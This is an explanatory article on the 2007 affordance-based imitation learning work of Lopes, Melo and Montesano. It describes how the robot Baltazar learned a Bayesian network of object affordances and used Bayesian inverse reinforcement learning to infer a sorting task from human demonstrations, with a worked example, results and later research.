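# Affordance-based imitation learning in robots: the 2007 work of Lopes, Melo and Montesano

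## Copying a movement and inferring a goal

Affordance-based imitation learning is a method for teaching a robot a task by demonstration. The robot first handles a variety of objects and builds a statistical model of what its actions do to them. Later, when it watches a person demonstrate a task, it uses the model to recognise the person's actions, and from these it infers what the person is trying to achieve. Manuel Lopes, Francisco S. Melo and Luis Montesano, of Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, presented the method in October 2007 in *Affordance-based imitation learning in robots*, a paper for a robotics conference in San Diego.

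An affordance is what an object lets a particular agent do with it. For example, a ball affords grasping only to a hand wide enough to close round it. The Lisbon work uses the word more narrowly, to mean the learned probabilities that link the robot's actions, an object's features (colour, shape, size) and the actions' effects. Effects are the changes the robot senses after acting, such as the object's speed or how long it touches the hand.

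The central claim is that a robot with such a model can learn a task from watching and then act correctly in situations that nobody demonstrated. The robot, Baltazar, is a humanoid torso with one arm and a head with two cameras. Its test task was a sorting game on a table. It had to put boxes into a container, tap small balls off the table, and only touch large balls, which were too big for it to handle well and which a person then removed. Lopes and colleagues had the robot learn how objects behave before it learned the task, because learning by experiment is slow. Once the robot knows how balls and boxes respond to a tap, it can use that knowledge in the sorting game and in any later task with similar objects.

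### Two problems of robot imitation

A person's arm and Baltazar's arm differ in size and joints, so a record of the person's joint angles is of little use to the robot. Roboticists call this the problem of body correspondence, meaning how one body's movements map to another's. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, point out that even identifying behaviour as imitation presupposes some mapping between the two agents. The mapping looks obvious between two animals of the same species, age and sex, but somebody has to supply it between a person and a machine.

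Before 2007, engineers had matched human actions to robot actions in several ways, including hand-written tables that pair each human action with a robot action. Lopes and colleagues match effects instead. If a ball shoots across the table after the person's hand has swung past, the robot computes which of its own actions would most probably have had that effect, and records the person's action as a tap. This step, called action recognition, does not require comparing the robot's arm with the person's. However, it treats two movements with the same effect as the same action, so details such as a particular style of grasping are lost.

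A demonstration includes a hand path, a speed, an order of steps, a choice of objects and a final arrangement, and the learner cannot reproduce all of it. Roboticists call the standard for a good copy an imitation metric. *A computational model of object affordances*, a 2010 book chapter by Montesano, Lopes and colleagues, gives an example in which a person grasped a small box. When the metric counted only the effect, the robot Baltazar grasped a small ball, although a small box was also on the table, because its model rated the ball as the surer grasp. When the metric also counted shape, Baltazar grasped the box. Each response was correct under the metric the engineers had chosen.

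Lopes and colleagues wanted the robot to get this standard from the demonstration itself. They criticize most earlier systems for ignoring sequences of actions, and the rest for merely copying observed sequences.

### Mimicry, emulation and goal inference

Suppose a guest watches a host clear the table after dinner. The host puts the plates in the sink, the bread in the cupboard and the paper napkins in the bin. The next evening the guest offers to clear the table.

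A guest who mimics repeats the host's movements without regard to their purpose. If bread is now where the plates stood, he puts the bread in the sink. A guest who emulates sees that the table ended up empty and gets the same result by any means, so he might sweep everything into the bin. A guest who infers the goal uses the whole performance as evidence of what the host wanted. If he infers that each kind of thing has its place, he can clear the table properly even when everything on it has moved.

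Melo, Lopes and colleagues (2007), in *A unified framework for imitation-like behaviors*, distinguish emulation from goal inference by how much of the demonstration the learner uses. Their emulating learner uses only the final state, while their goal-inferring learner uses every step. The emulating learner therefore learns the same thing from two completely different demonstrations that end in the same state.

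The group uses different labels for Baltazar's behaviour. In the October 2007 paper, Lopes and colleagues call it "real imitation" and set two conditions for this: the learner could not have learned the task without the demonstration, and it generalises what it observed instead of copying a motion. The 2010 chapter covers the same robot and the same sorting game, but in its conclusions Montesano and colleagues use the word "emulation". Editing may partly explain the difference, because the sentence containing that word is nearly identical to one in *Affordances, development and imitation* (Montesano, Lopes and colleagues, 2007). That paper covers simple games in which the robot reproduced a single observed effect, which is correctly called emulation.

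Biological usage adds to the confusion. *Abstraction Levels for Robotic Imitation* (Lopes, Melo and colleagues, 2010) borrows a classification in which an agent that adopts the goal but reaches it with different actions is a "goal emulator", and only an agent that also copies the action is an imitator. By that standard, a robot that always picks its own means would hardly ever imitate. But the same chapter classes the sorting game as goal inference, which is the clearest name for it. The term "emulation" is best kept for reproducing an observed end result by any means, and "real imitation" for acting on an inferred goal, as Lopes, Melo and Montesano used it in 2007.

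### States, policies and rewards

A computer can infer a goal only if the goal is expressed in a form it can calculate with. The Lisbon group took this form from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses numerical rewards to improve its behaviour by trial and error.

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. In the sorting game, it records which object, if any, is in the left place on the table and which is in the right. An action is something the robot can do, here a grasp, tap or touch on either side. The result of an action is partly a matter of chance, since a hand may slip or a ball may roll the wrong way, so the transition model gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A demonstration is a set of pairs, each a state and the action that the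 demonstrator took in it, and usually includes only some of the states.

The reward function represents the task by assigning each state a number for how desirable it is. An action can be worth taking even if it leads to a state that isn't desirable in itself, because that state may open the way to a better one, so the robot has to add up rewards over a whole run of future states. This sum discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a fixed number between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Discounting makes the robot prefer the quicker of two routes to the same reward, and it keeps an endless sum finite.

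Given a transition model and a reward function, finding the best policy is a routine computation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the reverse problem of finding a reward function that explains observed behaviour.

Inferring a reward function helps when the situation changes. Suppose the demonstrator only handled a box on the left. A robot that replays the recorded movement will reach left again and miss a box that is now on the right. A policy copied from the demonstration does somewhat better because it specifies an action for each state that came up, but it specifies none for the others. A reward function assigns a value to every state, shown or not, and combined with the transition model, it determines the best action in each. If the robot gets a new hand with a weaker grip, only the transition model has to change, and the robot can compute a new policy from the old reward. *Learning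 from humans*, an introduction to the subject in The Gradient, quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

How far this generalises depends on the list of states. Baltazar's reward function covers every arrangement of three kinds of object in two places, but it assigns no reward to states that include a new kind of object, such as a cup. Rewards that hold across different settings were still a research aim when Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, described them as the next advance for IRL and proposed to learn them from behaviour in two or more differing settings. Lopes and colleagues claim a more modest generalisation, to new arrangements of the same kinds of object on the table.

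### Where the parts came from

The psychologist James J. Gibson introduced the idea of affordances, which he set out in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). Montesano and colleagues explain it with a chair, which only a person of a certain height can sit on, and a tree, which only some animals can climb. The idea suits robotics because it ties knowledge about an object to the body that will use it. Baltazar's model, for example, describes what happens when the robot taps a ball, without requiring a general theory of balls.

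IRL had a shorter history. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and characterised the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The difficulty is that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. One that gives every state the same reward makes all policies equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented an algorithm that works despite some of this ambiguity. It may never recover the expert's reward function, but it produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by that unknown reward function.

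In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir developed Bayesian IRL, which uses the demonstration to assign a probability to each candidate reward function instead of choosing one. Human demonstrators tend to leave some states out and get others wrong. Melo and colleagues adopted a variation of Bayesian IRL because it tolerates both problems, which they say the classical algorithms do not.

A parallel line of work combined Bayesian methods with developmental psychology. Rao, Shon and Meltzoff (2007), in *A Bayesian model of imitation in infants and robots*, describe four stages through which infants learn to imitate: random "body babbling", copying body movements, copying actions on objects, and inferring intentions. For the last stage, they cite a study in which an adult tried to pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy but let his hands slip off the ends. The toy was too big for the hands of the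 18-month-olds who watched. They did not repeat the slipping movement, and some wedged one end between their knees and pulled on the other with both hands. Mimicry cannot explain this, and neither can emulation, because the adult never pulled the toy apart.

Lopes and colleagues do not cite this research, but their robot, Baltazar, follows a similar order. In *A Developmental Roadmap for Learning by Imitation in Robots*, published in April 2007, Lopes and Santos-Victor had laid out three stages for it: learning about its own body, then about objects, and finally from other people. Affordances belong to the second stage. They chose this order as much for practical reasons as for biological ones, since imitation needs so many other skills that building them all at once would be overwhelming.

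Two teams at the institute, both including Lopes and José Santos-Victor, had built the parts that the October paper combined. Montesano, Lopes, Alexandre Bernardino and Santos-Victor built the affordance network, a graph of probabilities that the robot learned from its own trials. By July 2007 they had Baltazar using it to play one-step games, in which the robot watched a person act on an object and then chose an object and an action that would have a similar effect. Montesano and colleagues wrote the reward functions for these games themselves, so the robot had no task to discover. Melo, Lopes, Santos-Victor and Maria Isabel Ribeiro developed the imitation formalism. Their method inferred rewards, but they assumed that the learner could already recognise the demonstrator's actions, and when they moved from simulation to the physical robot they showed only the emulating version.

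Bayesian IRL needs a transition model and the demonstrator's actions expressed in terms of the robot's own repertoire. The affordance network provides the actions directly and most of the information needed to build the model. Lopes, Melo and Montesano present the combination of the affordance network and Bayesian IRL as their contribution, and they claim no new algorithm for either part.

### From exploration to action

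Baltazar starts without a specific task. It grasps, taps and touches objects, senses what happens, and learns the affordance network from the results. The same network can then be used for many tasks.

The next step is to build a transition model for the task. The network predicts what an action does to an object, but it does not represent the left and right places on the table, so a human operator has to define the states of the sorting game and convert the predicted effects into probabilities of moving between them. In 2007 Lopes and colleagues had no automatic way of doing this and named it as future work.

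The robot then watches the demonstration as a series of states. It adds the observed effect to each state and infers the most probable action from that effect, which gives it the state-action pairs that IRL requires. Bayesian IRL searches for the reward function that best explains those actions. The robot uses that reward function and the transition model to compute a policy for the whole game, including any arrangement the demonstrator did not show, and begins to act. With a box on the left and a small ball on the right, Baltazar grasped the box and then tapped the ball.

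## How the robot learned what its actions do

Before Baltazar watched anyone play the sorting game, it spent several hundred trials handling coloured balls and boxes on a white table. Montesano and colleagues describe this stage most fully in their 2010 chapter. The robot's arm and head together have 14 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements). Each of its three actions, grasp, tap and touch, begins with the hand moving to a fixed position in view of the cameras. The robot then steers the hand to the object by sight. Baltazar had learned these two phases by practising, but the engineers programmed the last phase, in which the hand closes on the object, knocks it or touches it, because of the hardware's practical limits. The robot could therefore already make a grasping movement, but it still had to learn how different objects respond to one.

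The height of the robot's hand when it reaches the object still had to be set. In a first experiment, the robot tried grasps at various heights and learned how likely each height was to produce a long contact, the sign of a successful grasp. It could then adjust the height to the size of the object. For big objects, the probability of a long contact was zero at every height because they do not fit in the hand.

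### From sensor readings to categories

In each trial, a person put one object on the table and the robot picked an action at random. The robot recorded the object's features before its hand blocked the view, carried out the action, and recorded the effects. Nobody told it whether the action had succeeded. This helps make the knowledge reusable, because success depends on the task. A ball rolling off the table is a failure when the task is to hold it, but a success in the sorting game.

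The chapter reports 300 trials. *Modeling Affordances using Bayesian networks*, by Montesano, Lopes and colleagues, reports 250 trials with the same protocol and otherwise very similar results.

The robot stored colour as a histogram of hues and shape as five measurements, such as roundness and squareness. For each velocity, it fitted a straight line to the readings over a short time window and kept only the slope. For contact, it kept the line's offset, a rough guide to how long the contact lasted. A clustering algorithm called X-means, which chooses the number of groups itself, then sorted these continuous values into categories.

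| Variable | Kind | Values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | chosen by the robot | grasp, tap, touch |
| Colour | object feature | yellow, blue, two greens |
| Shape | object feature | ball, box |
| Size | object feature | small, medium, big |
| Object velocity | effect | small, medium, big |
| Hand velocity | effect | small, medium, big |
| Object-hand velocity | effect | small, medium, big |
| Contact | effect | none, short, long |

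The 2007 papers label the object-hand variable a distance instead of a velocity. The categories were imperfect, partly because changes in lighting put some objects in the wrong group, and the robot had to learn from data with those mistakes.

### Searching for the graph

The eight variables can combine in 5,832 ways, far too many for 300 trials to cover. A Bayesian network gets round this. It is a graph of variables whose arrows show which depend directly on which, with a probability table for each variable. The table for a variable has to cover only its "parents", the variables with arrows pointing to it. The probability of any complete combination is then a product of eight small terms:

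P(Y₁, …, Y₈) = P(Y₁ | parents of Y₁) × … × P(Y₈ | parents of Y₈)

The robot had to learn both the arrows and the tables. For the arrows, it used Bayes' rule to score each possible graph G against the trial data D:

P(G | D) = P(D | G) × P(G) / P(D)

P(G) is the probability given to the graph before any trials. P(D | G) is the probability of the data under that graph, averaged over all the tables the graph could have. The averaging lowers P(D | G) for graphs with needless arrows. An extra arrow makes a table larger, and unless the data support the arrow, the larger table spreads its probability over outcomes that never happened.

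Eight variables can form about 784 billion graphs without loops, too many to score individually, so Montesano and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from a distribution that is too large to calculate in full. The search starts from a random graph. A typical step proposes a small change, such as adding, removing or reversing an arrow, and compares the new graph with the current one. If the new graph is more probable, the search moves to it. If it is less probable, the search may still move, but the chance shrinks as the gap in probability grows. In the long run, the search visits each graph roughly in proportion to its probability. The comparison needs only the ratio of the two graphs' scores, so the unknown P(D) cancels out.

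Montesano and colleagues drew 5,000 samples and discarded an initial 500 steps, since early graphs still reflect the random start. This produced a set of graphs, each with a probability. They considered such a set useful early in learning, when a robot has too little data to justify choosing one model.

Data alone often cannot show which way an arrow in the graph should point. If big balls are slow, a graph with an arrow from size to velocity may fit the data as well as one with the arrow reversed. But the robot was experimenting, not just watching, and had set the action itself, so the learning method could rule out any arrow that made the action a consequence of something else in the trial. The same held for the choice of object.

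Once the graph was fixed, the robot filled in the probability tables mostly by counting. For example, if it had grasped small boxes 15 times and felt a long contact in 12, it would estimate the probability of a long contact as close to 12/15. Small "pseudo-counts", which represent prior belief, would pull the estimate slightly towards an even split. The robot can add later trials to the counts without starting again.

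To see how much experience the robot needed, Montesano and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of the trials at each of several sizes, found the most probable graph for each subset, and checked how well it fit the whole set. Beyond about 100 trials, more data improved the fit very little. In the learned network, shape and size affected both motion and contact, but colour had no bearing on any action's effects.

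The network's tables also matched how the balls had moved when tapped. Big balls averaged 17.5 pixels per frame in the camera image, compared with 33.4 for small balls and 34.3 for medium ones. The medium balls' speeds had about three times the variance of the small balls', so the network gave all three speed categories about equal probability for medium balls.

### One network, three uses

The robot can fix the values of some variables in the network and compute the probabilities of the rest. Given an action and an object, it predicts the effect. Given an object and an effect, it finds the action, either to recognise what somebody else has done or to plan its own action. Given an action and an effect, it picks out a suitable object. It does not need a value for every variable, which matters when it watches a person, because it cannot feel what the person's hand is touching.

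The one-step game in Montesano and colleagues' paper on development and imitation used these abilities together. Having seen an effect e, the robot chose the action a and object o that maximised

P(effect = e | action a, features of o)

Baltazar grasped a small ball after a person had grasped a small box because the network gave the small ball a 0.92 probability of success, compared with 0.88 for a big ball and only 0.52 for the box. When the researchers added shape to the goal, each object's score also included the probability that its shape matched the demonstrated one. This nearly ruled out the balls, so Baltazar chose the box despite the lower chance of success.

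The 0.88 for a big ball is odd because big objects do not fit in the hand. The figure probably measures visible effects, not successful grasps. The network in that paper had no contact variable, and the robot can match effects only as precisely as its sensors register them. A hand pressed against a ball it cannot hold may look much like a hand holding one, since in both cases the ball hardly moves and stays close.

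In another round the person tapped a small ball, which shot away. Baltazar had a big ball and a small box to choose from. Tapping the big ball had a 0.20 chance of producing the same effect and tapping the box had a 0.06 chance, while grasping either had no chance. Baltazar tapped the big ball, because the rule selects the action most likely to reproduce the effect, even when it will probably not work.

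### Recognising what a person did

Action recognition uses the network in reverse:

P(action | features, effects) ∝ P(effects | action, features) × P(action)

The robot computes this for each of its three actions and takes the most probable.

Montesano and colleagues first tested recognition on the robot's own trials. They left out one trial at a time, learned the network from the others, and used it to identify the action in the missing trial. It was right in more than 85% of cases without contact data and 98% with it. Most of the difference came from boxes. A box does not roll, so it moves about as little after a tap as after a touch, and the hand ends up in nearly the same place. But a tap makes only brief contact, so a contact sensor can easily distinguish the two.

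A robot watching a person has no such sensor reading. When Lopes and colleagues had a person perform several actions on different objects, Baltazar misidentified 10% to 15% of them, depending on the action, the person and the speed of the movement. They attribute the errors to the change in viewpoint. The robot had learned by watching its own arm from above, but it saw the person's arm from outside, so the same movement had a different path and speed in the image.

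Viewpoint is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Without contact data, Baltazar made errors at about the same rate on its own trials, which it saw from the viewpoint it had learned from. Confusing taps with touches probably accounts for many of the errors with people too, although the two tests used different actions and are not strictly comparable. If so, a better camera angle would help less than some way of judging contact from the image.

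### Turning the network into a model of the game

In the sorting game, which Lopes and colleagues call a recycling game, each of the two places on the table holds a large ball, a small ball, a box or nothing, which makes 16 states. A 17th state, "invalid", covers failed actions, such as dropping a ball in the middle of the table. The robot has three actions for each side, six in total.

The finding that colour does not affect how an object behaves kept the game to 17 states. If each kind of object had behaved differently in each of the four colours, the game would have needed 170.

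Lopes and colleagues built the game's transition model from one small diagram for each kind of object. A touch clears a large ball from its place with probability 1.0, a tap clears a small ball with probability 0.64, and a grasp clears a box with probability 0.55. Otherwise the object stays where it is or the game enters the invalid state. No other combination of action and object clears a place, so a robot that taps a box will never get it into the container. If a box is on the left and a small ball is on the right, for example, grasping on the left has a 0.55 probability of emptying the left place and leaving the ball on the right.

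Not all of these numbers could have come from the network. In the robot's own trials, a touch barely moved anything, so the 1.0 for large balls can only come from the game's rule that a person removes them once they are touched. Because of such rules, the human operator would have to build another model for each new task. Lopes and colleagues note that they could have included the game's state in the network and extracted the model automatically, but they preferred to keep the network general rather than limit it to that game.

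The model also does not account for one object blocking another. If the robot taps a ball on the right while another object is on the left, the ball will most likely stay put, but the model gives the tap its usual chance of success. The robot had only handled one object at a time, and its network has no variable for a second. A robot planning with this model has no reason to clear the left side first. Lopes and colleagues acknowledge the inaccuracy and rely on the later steps to work despite it.

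### Noisy categories

Baltazar's clustering put each reading entirely into one category. Osório, Bernardino and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with a ball in *Gaussian Mixture Models for Affordance Learning using Bayesian Networks*, a 2010 conference paper that they put online in 2024. If the line between small and large is a radius of 5 cm, a ball measured at 4.9 cm counts as small, although with a noisy sensor it could well be large. They instead gave each reading a probability of belonging to each category. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the true categories from the current probability tables and updating the tables from those estimates.

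They tested it in simulation on the network Baltazar had learned, whose tables contain 125 independent numbers. With 10,000 simulated trials and noisy sensors, the error in those numbers was 43.1% lower than with fixed categories. With 3,000 trials it was 7.7% lower, and with 300, the number of trials Baltazar had, it was no lower.

Osório and colleagues doubt that 300 trials can meaningfully determine 125 numbers. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the model improved little after 100 trials, but the two tests measured different things. The earlier test measured how well a graph explained the robot's own data, while the simulation compared each learned probability with a known true value, and its sensors may have been noisier than Baltazar's. The safest reading is that Baltazar had found the right dependencies, but that figures such as 0.55 and 0.64 are rough. Ten thousand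 trials would be more than thirty times what the robot collected, and Osório and colleagues question whether a robot could gather that many.

### Learning affordances from human video

Much recent work avoids this effort by learning from video of people. Bahl, Mendonca and colleagues (2023), in *Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics*, trained a model on first-person video. Software finds the first frame in which a hand touches an object, marks the points of contact, and tracks the hand afterwards. The model learns to predict the contact points and the hand's path from an image without the person in it, because a robot will not see a human hand when it works. Bahl and colleagues used these predictions on two kinds of robot in more than ten real-world tasks, for instance to decide where a robot should start exploring.

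Later work has used more data. *VLAff* (Oh, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) extracted affordances from about 204,000 episodes of human video and trained one model to predict where to touch, how to shape the hand and how to move. *BridgeACT* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used no robot demonstrations; its model learns from over 3,000 videos how a tool moves relative to its target. In single-object tasks, the "tool" is the human hand during training and the robot's gripper afterwards.

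*EgoLoAF* (2026) directly tested whether such information helps. Its humanoid robot learned four tasks from human recordings, once with information about how hand and object relate and once without it, under otherwise identical training. The information raised the mean task score from 53.2 to 73.1. This was almost as high as the 74.4 scored by a robot that had learned without the affordance information from people operating it remotely. The gains were largest in tasks where the robot had to handle objects several times and move its body in between.

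In these models, "affordance" usually means where to touch an object and how to move it. Baltazar's network instead predicted what would happen next, using a small set of categories. *AffordanceWAM* (2026) comes closer to that older sense because it combines maps of where to interact with a prediction of how the scene will change.

Learning from people also brings back the problem of body correspondence, which Baltazar avoided while learning affordances by using only its own hand. A grip that works for five fingers may be useless to a two-finger gripper. According to *ART* (2026), methods that use human affordances typically do not model how these translate to what the robot can do, which can lead to systematic errors. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, adds that human video shows the interactions people happened to perform, not everything a robot could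 validly do. The survey also covers two systems closer to Baltazar's approach, VAPO and HULC++, which learn affordances from a robot's own play.

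## How the robot inferred the task, and how well it did

With the affordance network and the transition model, Baltazar could turn a demonstration into a list of states and actions. It still had to find a reward function that would make those actions sensible. For each of many candidate reward functions, Bayesian IRL computes how someone pursuing that reward would act and compares the result with what the demonstrator did.

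### From a reward to a likelihood

Let r(x) be the reward that a candidate gives to state x. The value of the state, V(x), is the total discounted reward the robot can expect if it starts there and always acts as well as possible. Lopes and colleagues define it by an equation with V on both sides:

V(x) = max over actions a of [ r(x) + γ Σ Pₐ(x, y) V(y) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, Pₐ(x, y) is the probability that action a leads from state x to state y, and the sum runs over all next states y. A computer can solve the equation by starting from a guess and applying the right-hand side until the numbers stop changing. A companion quantity, Q(x, a), is the expected total if the robot takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards:

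Q(x, a) = r(x) + γ Σ Pₐ(x, y) V(y)

The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q. A perfect demonstrator would always take it, but people make mistakes and the robot sometimes misreads them. Bayesian IRL therefore gives every action some probability, and better actions more:

P(a | x, r) = exp(η Q(x, a)) / Σ exp(η Q(x, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and η is the confidence parameter. When η is 0, every action is equally likely under every reward, so a demonstration gives no information about the reward. As η grows, nearly all the probability goes to the best action.

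The likelihood of a demonstration under r is the product of these probabilities over all its pairs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of r after the demonstration (the posterior) is proportional to this likelihood times the probability of r beforehand (the prior). Lopes and colleagues used a uniform prior, which favours no reward function over another, and kept the most probable one.

The sorting game has 17 states, so a reward function is a list of 17 numbers, and there are far too many possible lists to try them all. The robot sampled them by Markov chain Monte Carlo, the kind of search it had used to find the affordance graph. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir describe a version called PolicyWalk, which moves between neighbouring points on a grid of possible rewards. Computing Q for each new reward would be slow, but a small change in reward often leaves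 the best policy unchanged, so PolicyWalk keeps the old policy until another action has a higher value than the one the policy chooses.

### A worked example

This example simplifies the game and is not one of the published experiments. The table holds one small ball, and the robot can tap, touch or grasp. A tap clears the ball with probability 0.64; otherwise the ball stays there. Once the table is empty, it stays empty. The discount factor is 0.9 and η is 1.

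Take the reward "empty is worth 1", with 0 for a ball on the table. An empty table earns 1 at every step for ever, so its value is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. For the ball state, the equation gives

V(ball) = 0.9 × (0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × V(ball)), so V(ball) ≈ 8.52

Q for a tap is also 8.52, since tapping is the best action. A touch or a grasp only wastes a step, so each has a Q of 0.9 × 8.52 ≈ 7.67. With these values, the formula gives a tap a likelihood of 0.540. If all states are worth 0, the three actions are equally good and a tap has a likelihood of 0.333. If states with the ball present are worth 1, tapping is a serious mistake and its likelihood is 0.0016.

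| Candidate reward | Likelihood of one tap | Posterior after one tap | After three taps | After two taps and a touch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty is worth 1 | 0.540 | 0.617 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| All states worth 0 | 0.333 | 0.381 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Ball present is worth 1 | 0.0016 | 0.002 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The last column shows the result when the person taps three times and the robot misreads one tap as a touch. The right reward still has the highest posterior, but this depends on η. With η = 5, three correctly read taps would raise its posterior to 0.96, but misreading one of them would lower it to 0.26, well below that of "all states worth 0". A higher η lets the robot learn faster from a careful demonstrator, but it also makes each error more harmful.

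### Many rewards for one behaviour

Doubling every reward doubles every V and Q, so the ranking of the actions and the best policy stay the same. But the likelihood changes, because exp(η × 2Q) equals exp(2η × Q), which is what doubling η would give. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) also point out, in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that rescaling a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged but alters the posterior.

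In the worked example, "empty is worth 2" gives a tap a likelihood of 0.733, so it fits better than "empty is worth 1", although both prescribe the same behaviour. With a faultless demonstration, larger rewards always fit better, up to the limit set by the user. With two taps and a touch, the fit is best when an empty table is worth about 1.63, because the formula then predicts a tap two times in three, the same proportion as in the demonstration. The size of an inferred reward therefore partly reflects how consistent the demonstrator looked, and is hard to interpret without η.

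Adding the same amount to every state's reward does not change the predicted behaviour, because it raises every Q-value equally. Other ambiguities depend on the task. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in which a high reward in any one of three states could explain the same behaviour.

Lopes and colleagues chose the most probable reward from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the average instead, because the highest point of a posterior with several peaks may be unrepresentative. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim later defended choosing the most probable reward, using a chain of five states in which the best policy is always to move right. The average reward sent the learner the wrong way in the leftmost state, or in two states with a uniform prior, even though the demonstration had shown the correct action in every state.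 Averaging had mixed in many rewards that contradict the demonstration, whereas the most probable reward gave the correct policy. Their example favours Baltazar's method, at least when the aim is to act well.

### Results in the sorting game

Lopes and colleagues first gave the robot an error-free demonstration of the best policy, and it recovered that policy. They then combined two optimal demonstrations that sometimes differed. For example, when a large ball was on the left and a box on the right, one demonstrator touched the ball first and the other grasped the box first. The robot again learned an optimal policy, choosing an action that one of the demonstrators had used.

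In a harder test, the demonstration omitted the action for a lone large ball on the right and wrongly showed a grasp on the right when there were two large balls. The robot learned to touch the ball in both cases. The other 13 actions in the demonstration were correct, and a reward that explained them also made clearing large balls worthwhile. In the transition model, only a touch clears a large ball, so the robot chose to touch it. A robot that copied the demonstration state by state would have had no action for the first arrangement and the wrong one for the second.

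These results are encouraging, but the game was easy. It has fifteen states with something on the table, and the demonstrations covered all of them or all but one. The evidence that Baltazar can act correctly in a state it wasn't shown therefore comes from only one state.

The list of states also limits what the robot could infer. Each state describes what is on the table but not where removed objects went, so no reward function over these states can distinguish a box in the container from a box on the floor. The robot sorts correctly because its transition model allows only one way to clear each kind of object, so the goal of emptying the table is enough to produce the whole policy. Lopes and colleagues list the policies the robot learned but not the reward functions, so it is unclear whether the robot inferred this simple goal or a more complicated one.

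### The error test

Lopes and colleagues tested how many misread actions the inference could tolerate by running 100 trials at each of several error rates. Each trial used 45 state-action pairs, three for each of the 15 arrangements, taken from three optimal policies. At error rates up to 15%, about 1% of the actions in the learned policy were wrong. Baltazar misread people's actions 10% to 15% of the time, so the researchers concluded that its recognition was good enough.

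A rough calculation suggests that the inference did more than pick the most common reading for each arrangement. If the robot misreads each action independently with probability 0.15, at least two of the three readings for an arrangement will be wrong about 6% of the time. A robot that copied the most common reading, and settled ties at random, would choose the wrong action in roughly 5% of arrangements. Bayesian IRL can do better because one reward function has to account for all 45 pairs, so correct readings in some arrangements help outweigh errors in others.

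That comparison assumes that errors are independent, and Lopes and colleagues do not say how they generated theirs. Real misreadings follow patterns, such as the confusion between taps and touches on boxes that Montesano and colleagues found. This confusion would do little harm in the sorting game, where a competent player grasps boxes and never taps or touches them. Errors with large balls are more worrying, because a touch and a failed grasp may look much the same.

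More demonstrations do not help when the robot makes the same mistake every time. In the worked example, if it misreads all three taps as touches, the reward "ball present is worth 1" gets a posterior of 0.72 and the right reward gets 0.07. In the full game, the robot might still infer the right reward from correct readings of other objects, but the error test does not show whether it would unless the errors in that test were also systematic.

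Lopes and colleagues also tested the two steps separately, using single actions for recognition and demonstrations with controlled errors for inference. They do not report how often the robot learned the game when it inferred the task from its own readings of a person's play. Their 1% figure is best read as a sign that the full system could work, but the controlled errors may have been easier to handle than real ones.

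### Where emulation did better

Some months before, Melo and colleagues had compared reward inference with simpler ways of using a demonstration. They borrowed categories from the study of animals, where several kinds of behaviour look like imitation. In stimulus enhancement, an animal pays more attention to things it has seen another animal handle. In contextual learning, it discovers a new use for an action it already knows, such as throwing a coconut. In response facilitation, seeing another animal do something, often with a reward, makes it more likely to do the same. Melo and colleagues matched each category to a way of learning:

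| Does the learner know the reward? | What it uses from the demonstration | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | the sequence of states | emulation |
| Yes | the action taken in each state | stimulus enhancement |
| Yes | how actions change the state | contextual learning |
| Yes | the same, plus the rewards received | contextual learning and response facilitation |
| No | the final state | emulation |
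| No | every state, action and result | "real" imitation |

A learner that is given the reward function could learn the task alone, so a demonstration only saves it time. In a simulated version of the sorting game, a learner using only trial and error reached an empty table in 34.6% of 200 steps. Learners that also had a good demonstration did so in 41.5% to 42.0%.

Two of the learners did not know the reward. The emulating learner took the last state of the demonstration as its goal, giving it a reward of +10 and every other state −1. It found an optimal policy from both a good demonstration and a bad one. The other learner inferred a reward from the whole demonstration and did well only when the demonstration was good. After the bad demonstration, its policy was right by the rules of the game in only three of the 15 arrangements with something on the table. Baltazar, the physical robot,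 ran the emulating version.

Emulation did so well because both demonstrations ended with an empty table, and the true reward in this version of the game was +10 for an empty table and −1 otherwise. The learner therefore inferred exactly the right reward from the final state alone, however badly the demonstrator had played.

This is consistent with the later result, in which Baltazar corrected a wrong action. The method can treat a single mistake among 13 correct actions as noise, but if a demonstrator plays badly throughout, the reward that best explains the play may be a bad one. Melo and colleagues do not describe how poor their bad demonstration was, so the comparison cannot show how bad a demonstration the method can tolerate.

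They preferred inference because a learner that looks only at the final state cannot learn a task in which it matters how that state is reached. Inference also lets the user set, through η, how closely the learner should follow the demonstration. They acknowledged that their very simple task did not show the full potential of the methods. The argument is sound, but testing it would require a game in which two demonstrations end in the same state but represent different tasks. The October 2007 experiment used nearly the same game, so it did not test the argument.

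### Wrong models of the world

Lopes and colleagues expected the robot to recognise the task even with a somewhat inaccurate transition model, and to improve its policy by practice if necessary. Their model had at least one known error, since it ignored the possibility of one object blocking another. Suppose a demonstrator always clears the left side first because a ball on the right would otherwise be stuck. In the robot's model either order works equally well, so only the reward can explain the habit. The robot might wrongly infer that an empty left side is desirable in itself. It would still act correctly in the original setup, but might fail if someone rearranged the table.

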